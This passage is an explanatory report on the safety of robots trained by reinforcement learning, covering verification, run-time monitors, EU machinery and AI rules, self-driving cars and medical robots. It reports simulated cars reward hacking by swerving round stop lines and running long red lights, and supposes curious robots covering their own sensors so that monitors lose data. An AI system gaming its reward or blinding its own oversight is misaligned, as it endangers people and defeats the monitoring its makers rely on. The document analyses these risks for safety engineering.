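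Most of these tools check one decision at a time. Of the methods that Marzari and colleagues compare, only three check further ahead. A policy can pass at every step and still cause a collision if small errors add up, so a complete proof also needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond. The calculated range of possible positions then tends to widen with every step. If it started at 2 centimetres and widened by 10% per step, it would exceed 2 metres after 50 steps, which take a typical walking robot one second. The calculation could then no longer rule out a collision in a normal room.

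A proof also depends on how much sensor error it assumes. Engineers might prove that a robot stops for a wall if its distance readings are within 5 centimetres of the truth. If the sensor sticks at 3 metres while the wall is half a metre away, the proof no longer applies. They could try to allow for larger errors, but no policy can tell a wall from open floor if both produce the same readings.

### Can the proof survive further learning?

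*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) introduces a method that lets a policy keep learning without invalidating an earlier safety proof. Engineers first list the situations in which at least one action is dangerous, and the actions that are safe in each. Starting from a safe policy, a program then calculates how far each of the network's parameters can move before the policy might choose a dangerous action in one of those situations. If later training moves a parameter past its limit, the program moves it back.

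For example, a robot at the top of the stairs might give turning back a score of $2a$ and going forward a score of $b$, then choose the action with the higher score. At first, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so it turns back. If each may change by at most 0.3, the lowest possible score for turning back is 1.4 and the highest for going forward is 1.3, so the robot will still turn back whatever it learns within those limits. If training would raise $b$ to 1.8, the program sets it to 1.3 instead.

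Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In one, Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. The method kept the agent safe on the original task while it learned a new one. With a common alternative, which only discourages large changes to important parameters, the agent sometimes lost its safe behaviour.

The proof covers only what the engineers listed for the original task, not new dangers in the new task, which a curious robot is especially likely to run into. A home also has too many situations to list, unlike a grid world. The robot must recognise where it is, because it will not turn back from stairs that its camera does not show.

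### A simple controller in reserve

A run-time monitor checks each action while the robot is working. If the action looks unsafe, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a simple program, such as one that stops the robot. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the simple program work together, not that every action of the neural network is safe. The network can keep learning because the monitor stays the same.

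Monitors are already in use on industrial robots. The robots in the Surrealist tests had a safety layer that stopped them when their speed would make them hit a nearby obstacle. The engineers counted these stops as a cause of failed runs, since a stopped robot does not reach its goal. Stopping can also be unsafe, because a two-legged robot that just cuts power to its motors will fall over.

The evidence is more limited for neural-network policies. Marzari and colleagues note that monitors with guarantees have mostly worked in environments with a limited number of situations and actions. On more complicated robots, the monitor may have to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour from data, and then someone has to verify the monitor too.

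A learned boundary can also be too strict. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, trained a simulated agent to travel around a block while staying within a learned set of safe situations. With fewer than 125 examples, the agent often failed to reach its goal, and the set shrank until the agent treated every move as unsafe and stayed where it was. When the program discarded recent unsuccessful attempts from its memory, 25 examples were enough. This made the agent more useful, but by making it more optimistic about where it could go.

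Anisimov and colleagues warn that a monitor can also hide a policy's decline. A learning robot might gradually unlearn slowing down near people while its monitor prevents every collision, so an observer would see no change. The maker should therefore record how often the monitor intervenes. A rise from once a day to once a minute would show that the robot now depends on the monitor, and that a fault in the monitor would be much more dangerous than before.

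### When one sensor misleads both

A policy and its monitor provide good protection if they fail independently. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in 100. Together they would let a dangerous action through once in 100,000 hours. But if the same two programs share a camera, and a fault in it makes both miss a person in the robot's path once in 10,000 hours, the robot will act dangerously about once in 9,000 hours, which is about 11 times as often.

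For most machines, engineers can estimate the rate of sensor faults from how long a component usually lasts. That estimate would be too low for a curious robot that had learned to cover its lens or rub its microphone for reward, because the robot itself would be causing faults. Its monitor would then lose sensor data whenever the robot did this.

A monitor needs a sensor that the robot can't reach or influence, such as a camera on the wall or a laser scanner behind a guard. The monitor can also compare two sensors and stop the robot when they disagree. This comparison adds false alarms and can't detect a problem that affects both sensors in the same way, such as thick smoke in front of two cameras.

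### EU rules for machines that change after sale

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and applies from 20 January 2027. It does not cover most road vehicles, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, or household appliances that come under certain other EU laws on electrical products. A household robot arm might therefore be exempt, though the same arm in a restaurant kitchen would probably be covered.

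Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including foreseeable hazards from "an intended evolution" of its behaviour. Its control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must also prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. It must be "possible at all times to correct the machinery". The machine must also be able to record its software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

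The requirement for a defined task is hard to apply to a robot that learns without one. Its manufacturer could perhaps define the task as exploring the objects on a particular table, and could specify the movement space more easily. Another rule addresses damaged sensors more directly by requiring protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A robot should therefore stop if it covers the camera that detects people. Dean and colleagues' published warning would make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour.

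According to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery. Two of them cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". These two categories apply only when the learned behaviour ensures a safety function. If a curious policy only chooses the robot's movements and a separate fixed controller prevents collisions, the policy would probably not need an outside assessment on this ground. The regulation may therefore encourage manufacturers to keep learning out of the safety system.

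The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that learned during development but is now frozen. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that several manufacturers' associations complained that the meaning of these categories was still unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay in November 2025. The associations left the request out of an updated paper in 2026 without giving a reason.

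### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also has a provision for systems that keep learning. Normally, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the law, after any substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which shows the wording from before the 2026 amendments, says that changes to systems that "continue to learn" do not count as a substantial modification if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and the technical documentation describes them. The Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule's purpose, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

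This works well for a robot that will only adjust its grip to the owner's plates. It is harder to apply to a robot driven by curiosity, because the benefit of curiosity is that designers don't have to decide in advance what the robot will learn. A manufacturer might instead specify limits on the changes, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or the parameter limits in Anisimov and colleagues' method. The article does not say whether such limits would be specific enough.

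In July 2026, the European Union postponed many of the AI Act's rules and changed how the act applies to machinery. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
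| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in certain regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

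Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because voluntary standards can't replace legal requirements. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake doesn't engage and no record shows why. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* argues instead that the change moves the protection to another law without removing it.

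The uncertainty is real, but smaller than a two-year gap in the rules would be. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires records of the forklift's safety-related decisions, at least if its software counts as self-evolving. Under the new dates, the AI Act's product rules would not have applied before August 2028 anyway. The outcome depends mainly on whether the Commission writes the new requirements on time and makes them as strict as the old ones.

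For robots that keep learning, the omission of Article 43 could matter more than the delay. This article of the AI Act deals with new assessments after a system has changed, and it is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. The change must be "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer", create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and make certain physical or protective measures necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. The definition does not mention changes that a machine learns by itself. If a robot learned to throw glasses and a software update could stop it, the new behaviour might be dangerous without counting as a substantial modification.

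## What would this mean for self-driving cars?

Most road vehicles fall under laws other than the Machinery Regulation, but driving was one of the two uses that worried Dean and colleagues. The closest test of their concern so far used a simulated car that learned to drive from curiosity alone.

### A car with no driving reward

In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a car in CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use. Ten times a second, the car received a picture of the road ahead and chose one of three steering positions and one of three throttle settings. Its reward was ensemble disagreement, measured as the variance among eight small networks' predictions of what the car's world model would register next. The car learned its policy from sequences generated by the world model, each 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds, long.

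The car practised for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving, in one small town. The researchers then froze the policy and tested it on four routes in that town and four in a town it had never seen. A trip succeeded if the car reached the end without hitting anything, crossing a lane marking, leaving the road or driving the wrong way. For comparison, they trained cars with two other curiosity rewards, prediction error and random network distillation (RND), using the same kind of world model and the same amount of practice.

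Finally, each car trained for another 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes, with a task reward for avoiding collisions. Another car trained with that reward from the start, for 510,000 steps. The table shows the average share of successful trips.

| Reward during the main training | Frozen, training town | Frozen, new town | After task training, training town | After task training, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
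| Ensemble disagreement | 75.7% | 73.2% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Prediction error | 62.6% | 48.6% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| RND | 68.6% | 55.8% | 93.6% | 88.8% |
| Task reward throughout | – | – | 92.1% | 88.4% |

The RND car, which nobody had rewarded for driving well, completed about three in four trips, even in an unfamiliar town. It also learned to avoid collisions better than the car trained only on that task. Its advantage was smaller in lane following, where it scored 95.0% in the new town against the task-trained car's 93.7%. The task-trained car was perfect in the town it knew.

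The driving was much easier than real driving. The simulator coloured each pixel by the kind of object it showed, so the car never had to recognise a road or a pedestrian. This also removed flickering advertisements, rain and most other visual noise that might distract a curiosity-driven car. The car could not brake, only coast, and its throttle never went above 30%. It also received no directions, so it is unclear how it so often took the turns the test routes required. Khanzada and Kwon say the scores measure steady driving and handling junctions, not navigation.

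### What people decided anyway

The car earned no points for good driving, but people chose what would end each practice drive. A drive ended as soon as the car hit something, left the road, crossed a lane marking, went the wrong way or had stood almost still for a minute. The car then started again at a random place.

The car probably learned much of its caution from these endings, although Khanzada and Kwon did not test this. The reward is a variance, which cannot be negative, so every extra step of driving adds to the total reward or leaves it unchanged. With their discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of $r$ per step is worth about $100r$ if the car keeps driving. A crash brings one last reward and ends all later ones, so the car would gain from crashing only if the crash made its networks disagree about 100 times as much as an ordinary moment does. Burda and colleagues' agents avoided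 dying in video games for a similar reason.

The endings may have affected the other two curious cars differently. According to the published formulas, the researchers rescaled the rewards for prediction error and RND:

$$r = \frac{g - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the raw measure of surprise, $\mu$ is its recent average, $\sigma$ is its recent spread and $\epsilon$ is 1. On a familiar road, $g$ is below average and the reward is negative. If the reward is −0.1 per step, continuing to drive is worth about −10, and crashing at once would avoid that loss. The scaling may therefore explain some of disagreement's lead over the other rewards. The effect can't have been overwhelming, because the other two cars still completed at least about half of their trips.

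A simple test would be to let practice drives continue after the car crosses a lane marking. If the car then wandered across the road, it had been staying in its lane because crossing a marking ended the drive, rather than out of curiosity.

Ending a drive on contact also leaves a gap, because it doesn't discourage near misses. A car that passed a few centimetres from a cyclist would keep earning its reward, and might even earn more than usual, because its networks would have had little training on such moments. Khanzada and Kwon acknowledge that seeking novelty can expose a car to more danger without making it a better driver. A car learns which events end a drive by causing them, so this kind of training has to stay in a simulator.

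### Cars that practise against copies of themselves

Self-play is a more common way to train a car without human examples. Every vehicle in the simulation runs the same policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The cars earn a reward for reaching their destinations and lose points for collisions, so this is not unsupervised RL. Comparing the two methods helps show which surprises remain when designers do set a task.

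Researchers at Apple took this furthest in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025). They built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At their price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

The reward had nine parts, including points for reaching goals and penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. Each car received its own random weights for these parts, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Cars had no information about each other's weights, so each had to learn to cope with all these driving styles. The researchers also programmed up to 5% of cars to be occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% to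 brake sharply for no reason.

When the researchers later set every car to put safety first, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the simulated cars met only copies of themselves, and they received the positions of nearby vehicles from the simulator instead of having to work them out from camera images. In a separate test with recorded street scenes, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers judged that only five of these were both avoidable and the car's fault. They caution that none of this shows how the policy would perform on a physical road.

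Even with a carefully chosen reward, the researchers had to prevent the car from running red lights to avoid long waits. The discount factor makes later rewards worth less, so a long wait can reduce the car's total reward by more than the penalty for running the light. Suppose arriving is worth 1 point, the penalty for running the light is 0.5, and the car makes a decision every 0.3 seconds with a discount factor of 0.99. After a 10-second wait, arriving is still worth 0.72, more than the 0.5 left after running the light. After a one-minute wait, it is worth only 0.13, so the car would get a higher reward by running the light.

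Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less. Their policy has no memory of how long it has been waiting, so it kept waiting at the much longer lights in later tests. This worked only because the designers had foreseen the problem.

### Loopholes in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a similar method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, with a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to put the policy in a real car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. In CARLA, their better policy collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's, but it broke many more traffic rules.

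The training simulator took points from a car that crossed the stop line on red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and classed about 16% as this kind of reward hacking. Most of the others occurred because CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, whereas the training simulator penalised only crossing the line on red.

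The cars also ignored stop signs, because the reward included no penalty for driving past them. The map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, so the researchers treated them all as give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

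Another test suggested that the policy did not use these signs at all. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which two cars would collide if neither slowed down, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

This works in self-play because both cars follow the same policy, and one slows down when the other doesn't. Any convention will do as long as everyone shares it, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to stop and might not brake in time. Pedestrians would have trouble too, as the car stopped in only 39% of cases when somebody was waiting at a crossing. When somebody was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of cases and behind them in 71%.

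Gigaflow's cars rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its traffic-light reward was very similar to theirs. They do not know why the results differ so much, but they know how to close the loophole, for example by also penalising a car for driving through the junction while the light is red. If the cars had been rewarded only for disagreement, swerving round the stop line would not have counted as a fault.

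### Half an hour of human driving

Adding a little human driving data to the training is one way to avoid strange conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their cars a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They point out that this reward does not stop a car from driving to its goal in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

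They first trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of recorded human driving. During self-play, they then added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \lambda \sum_a \tau(a) \log \frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the copying network gives to action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is the probability under the car's own policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at a narrow gap the copying network would wait 90% of the time. The sum is 1.76 if the car's policy waits only 10% of the time, but 0.04 if it waits 80% of the time. The car can still depart from human habits where that earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

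The researchers tested the cars in traffic where every other vehicle repeated the movements of a recorded human driver.

| Outcome | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that were the car's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Collisions when all cars shared the policy | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The human data also made crashes less severe. Without it, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% in the best version with human data. This was partly because the cars drove more slowly, taking 64 steps on average to finish instead of 38.

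Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, give one reason simulated cars rush. In several earlier simulations, a car earned its reward on reaching the goal and then disappeared, so the reward encouraged speeding and gave no incentive to arrive in a state to keep driving. Their method rewards each action by the logarithm of its probability under a model of human driving. An action that people would choose half the time lowers the reward by 0.69, and one they would choose 1% of the time lowers it by 4.6.

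These results are encouraging, but recorded drivers cannot react to the car, and some drive into it from behind. On the 200 hardest scenes, the cars with human data were at fault in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would hold on real roads.

The same penalty could be added to a curiosity reward, since it does not depend on where the reward comes from. It would probably make a car trained this way easier to predict, just as recordings of human movement did for Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid. But it would also discourage the car from exploring unfamiliar situations, which is the purpose of a curiosity reward.

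### How companies train cars for the road

Most companies and research groups still rely much more heavily on human driving than this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes copying recorded human drivers as the dominant way to train systems that turn camera images directly into a planned path. *DriveZero*, by the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi EV (2026), also says that most existing systems learn by copying human drivers.

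Recordings of human driving contain few mistakes, so a car that learns by copying them has no example of how to recover once it drifts somewhere a human driver would not have been, and its errors grow. Companies are adding reinforcement learning to address this well-known weakness. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using self-play to prepare autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events, such as a driver hesitating on a slip road just as the vehicle in front brakes hard.

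Xiaomi EV has put a policy trained by RL on real roads. The policy started from random settings and did not learn from human demonstrations, although recorded drives supplied the starting scenes and the goals. Its reward at each step was

$$r = h + (1-d)\left(g + \frac{1}{110}\,q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5 q_6\right)$$

where $h$ is a penalty for serious events that end the drive, $d$ is 1 if such an event has happened and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_1$ to $q_6$ each lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a car cannot make up for poor safety with a smooth ride. If one score drops to 0.1 and the others stay at 1, the car earns a tenth of the normal amount for that step.

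This reward is based entirely on the task, with no term for novelty or surprise. The version that Xiaomi EV tested on public benchmarks learned in simulation, in about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The company then used its own recordings to train a version for real traffic, with self-play switched on, and installed it in a small fleet. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded city road but gives no crash rate.

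There is no public evidence that any company runs cars on the road that learn from intrinsic reward or change their own driving policy while driving. Such cars could exist, because companies publish only part of what they do. The 2020 warning does not apply literally to the cars that companies have described.

### When a whole fleet does something unexpected

Self-driving cars that are not built to be curious can still surprise their makers. In November 2026, California barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second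 time that year, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Nothing suggests that unsupervised RL was involved, but the case shows how unexpected behaviour spreads in a fleet. Unlike human drivers, cars with the same software are likely to misread a closed road in the same way wherever the same situation arises. Shared software also makes the problem easier to correct, since the company can withdraw every car from freeways at once and later send them all the same repair. The repair can take time, however. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls did not yet have a fix.

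A fleet of self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still do things that no human driver would. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. Because the analysis measures injuries, it would not include a car that drove into a closed road and hurt nobody.

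Even this much driving provides little evidence about the rarest accidents. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. By the $3/n$ rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but it has changed its software along the way, so not all of those miles are evidence about the current version.

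If each car learned on its own, there would be much less evidence that any one car was safe. If 3,000 cars, each with its own policy, had driven the 270 million miles between them, each policy would have been tested over only 90,000 miles. A car that had never crashed in that distance might still crash once every 30,000 miles.

### If camera, lidar and microphone stop agreeing

Self-driving cars often carry several kinds of sensor. Cameras are good at identifying objects, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is good at locating them. Microphones can pick up a siren before the ambulance is in view. A car that combines these sensors can use one to catch another's errors, as long as it can detect which ones are working.

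A calculation shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose an obstacle is in the car's path at one moment in 1,000. The camera and the lidar each detect an obstacle 99% of the time and raise a false alarm 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows how likely an obstacle is after the camera reports one.

| Lidar | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|
| Also reports an obstacle | 91% |
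| Car knows it is broken and ignores it | 9% |
| Reports a clear road | 0.1% |

If the lidar fails and always reports a clear road, and the car still relies on it, the car will ignore nearly everything its camera detects. The car would be safer with no lidar at all. If the lidar instead reported obstacles everywhere, the car would brake for nothing whenever the camera also gave a false alarm, and another vehicle might hit it from behind.

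A sensor can also give the car wrong information while working perfectly. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, an object 50 metres ahead appears almost 90 centimetres to one side of its true position. A parked car could then seem to stick out into the lane, or a pedestrian at the edge of the lane could seem to be on the pavement. Losing a microphone is usually less serious because the car can still detect an ambulance's flashing lights, though it may react later than it should.

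A car trained with Dean and colleagues' reward would have a reason to seek out such disagreement. It could follow a lorry closely through the rain, so that spray covered its camera while the sounds of traffic kept changing, or stop next to noisy roadworks that were out of view. Both behaviours would be easy to learn by trial and error, because the car could undo and repeat them. Following a lorry that closely is dangerous even with clean sensors. No experiment has tested whether a car would learn either behaviour.

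Ensemble disagreement, the reward in *InDRiVE*, would be less likely to make a car dirty its camera, because that reward fades as the networks train on noise. The simulated car in CARLA had no way to dirty its camera, so its good results don't show whether this would happen.

### Approval for software that changes

Vehicle rules are mostly designed for software that changes only when the manufacturer writes a new version and sends it to the cars. UN Regulation No. 156, which dates from 2021 and applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, contact them again.

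The regulation treats an update as a package that moves the software to a new version. A car that adjusted its own network would receive no package, so it is unclear whether the regulation would cover the change. The regulation also provides for an identifier that shows which approved software a car is running, but a single identifier could not describe every car if each one learned separately.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated driving, but only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Manufacturers must show that they manage safety throughout the system's life. UN regulators have also drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe) and on monitoring cars in use. For a car that kept learning, monitoring would matter more than the first approval.

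In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before it goes on the road. If the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, which may only require a software update. This works well when thousands of cars share the same fault. If each car had learned different behaviour, the agency and the manufacturer would first have to find out which cars had learned something dangerous. States can act through their own permits, as California did with Waymo.

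The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses more on what happens after approval. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how each vehicle drives. The act lets the government change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

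Under the British approach, it would matter less whether a new habit came from an update or from the car's own learning, because the company would be responsible either way. The company would still have to show that a car that had changed since its last test met the standard.

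## What would this mean for robots in healthcare?

Healthcare was the other use that worried Dean and colleagues. A self-driving car should never touch a person, but most medical robots have to, so their designers cannot forbid contact. The harm an unexpected movement could do depends on the robot's job.

| Robot | Contact it needs | What an unexpected movement could do |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Grips, cuts and burns tissue inside the body | Tear a blood vessel or pierce the bowel |
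| Robot that feeds, dresses or lifts people | Touches the mouth and limbs, or carries a person's weight | Push a fork too far, twist a weak shoulder or drop someone |
| Exoskeleton | Pushes the joints of the person wearing it | Push a leg at the wrong moment and cause a fall |

The person may also be unable to move away from the robot. A patient under anaesthetic cannot flinch, someone with paralysis may be unable to push a feeding arm aside, and someone wearing an exoskeleton is strapped into it.

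### Surgical robots learn by copying surgeons

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, report about 3.15 million operations with da Vinci surgical robots in 2025. In these operations the robot follows a surgeon's hand movements and makes no decisions. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, cite a survey of 49 surgical robots that US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023. In the survey, 86% of the robots only assisted a surgeon, three could carry out part of a procedure under supervision, and none could operate without supervision.

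Research robots can do more. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the two tubes attached to a pig's gallbladder. It learned by imitating about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In tests on eight others, all outside a living body, it finished the job every time without help. Electronics360 reported that it was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

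The robot uses two networks. The first takes in camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary language, such as to move the left gripper closer, and the second turns that instruction into movement. According to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), people also deliberately caused errors, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. In one test, the robot moved to clip both tubes at once, and the first network redirected it to one.

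These staged mistakes gave the robot some of the experience it could have gained by exploring, but because people chose them, it may be unprepared for mistakes that nobody staged. Eight successes are also weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have a 5% chance of passing all eight tests. Longer operations are harder because they give the robot more chances to fail. If an operation had 20 steps and the robot succeeded at each 99% of the time, it would complete only 82% of operations.

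Later systems have operated on living animals. Yee and colleagues attached sensors to surgeons' ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations, totalling 135 minutes, on four rabbits. They used these recordings to train a policy for two robot arms to remove an appendix, then tested it on four other rabbits. It succeeded in three, taking between 15 and 34 seconds to grasp the appendix, lift it and cut it with an electric current. A surgeon supervised, told the policy which stage the operation had reached, and could take over at any moment.

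The fourth attempt failed because one arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control, and a separate program that enforces joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could move it. The surgeon finished by hand, and all four rabbits survived the following week of observation. The cutting current turned on only if the policy requested it twice in a row with the cutting tool's jaws closed, and a person could block it with a switch.

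Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator to choose their policy. When they let more of the image-processing network adapt to the demonstrations, it predicted the surgeons' movements more accurately, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The design with the fewest safety violations was useless because it never closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. The design they chose completed the approach safely in 81% of runs and had a violation in the other 19%. It had none in later tests on dead and living rabbits.

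Policies trained by reinforcement learning have also been tested in live animals. Yee and colleagues describe earlier work in which policies trained in simulation with task rewards held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) tested a policy that grasped and stretched the bowel of a live pig while a person controlled another instrument. Letting the robot hold the camera is less risky, and *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tested this throughout complete operations on living subjects. Surgeons controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in 2026, as Cockerill (2026) explained in *World First*.

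### Dressing, feeding and walking

Robots that help with daily life have been tried on people more often. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), Hao, Wang and colleagues trained a dressing policy in simulation and adjusted it with a small amount of real data from a camera and a force sensor. They tested it on 12 people in 264 trials. The robot pulled long sleeves onto people's arms even when their arms moved.

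Jenamani and colleagues (2025) built FEAST, a robot that can feed people, offer them a drink and wipe their mouths. They tested it in the homes of two people who need help eating, serving each three meals. The robot follows a program with adjustable settings, and a language model changes those settings when the user asks for something different. This lets the robot adapt without discovering new movements of its own.

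*Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hip exoskeleton whose controller learned by reinforcement learning on simulated bodies with muscles. The controller then worked on real people without further training. The exoskeleton reduced the energy they used by 24% when walking, 13% when running and 15% when climbing stairs.

Controllers trained by RL have already moved people's bodies. But the exoskeleton's controller was rewarded for a defined task, trained in simulation, and tested on able-bodied people. A stroke patient with one weak leg may respond quite differently to the same push.

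### Why has curiosity not reached patients?

Searches of two research databases in December 2026 found no surgical, catheter or ultrasound robots trained with intrinsic reward or skill discovery. The searches did not cover assistive robots or exoskeletons. The closest result involving people was *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), which is not about medicine.

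Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learning surgical robots and found no report of a robot trained by RL operating autonomously inside a living person. They sorted the studies by type of reward but had no category for intrinsic reward. Their review would have missed some recent work, because most of their searches ended in May 2025 and they excluded nearly all new preprints.

The gap exists mainly because harm to a patient cannot be undone. Curiosity would also reward some kinds of harm. A world model trained on routine operations would predict sudden bleeding much less accurately than a clean cut, so a robot rewarded for prediction error would get a larger reward for causing the bleeding. Movements made only to teach the robot something also do not benefit the patient.

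A robot also cannot start an operation over. In the rabbit study, even the surgeons giving demonstrations rehearsed the cut several times without current, because they could divide each appendix only once. The *URLB* benchmark allows 2 million steps of practice on intrinsic reward. At five decisions a second, the rate used in the live rabbits, this would take 111 hours, about 11,700 times as long as the longest of the three appendectomies.

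The third obstacle is that bodies differ from one another and from their simulated versions. Yee and colleagues found that practice on dead tissue gave no clear benefit once the policy had enough data from living animals. They also trained a network to recognise the stage of the operation from video, but in the live rabbits its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 25% of the time, so the surgeon had to identify the stage instead. GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots, completed a whole suturing task in *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), but when Yee and colleagues adapted it to the appendectomy in their simulator, none of its 24 saved versions closed a jaw on tissue.

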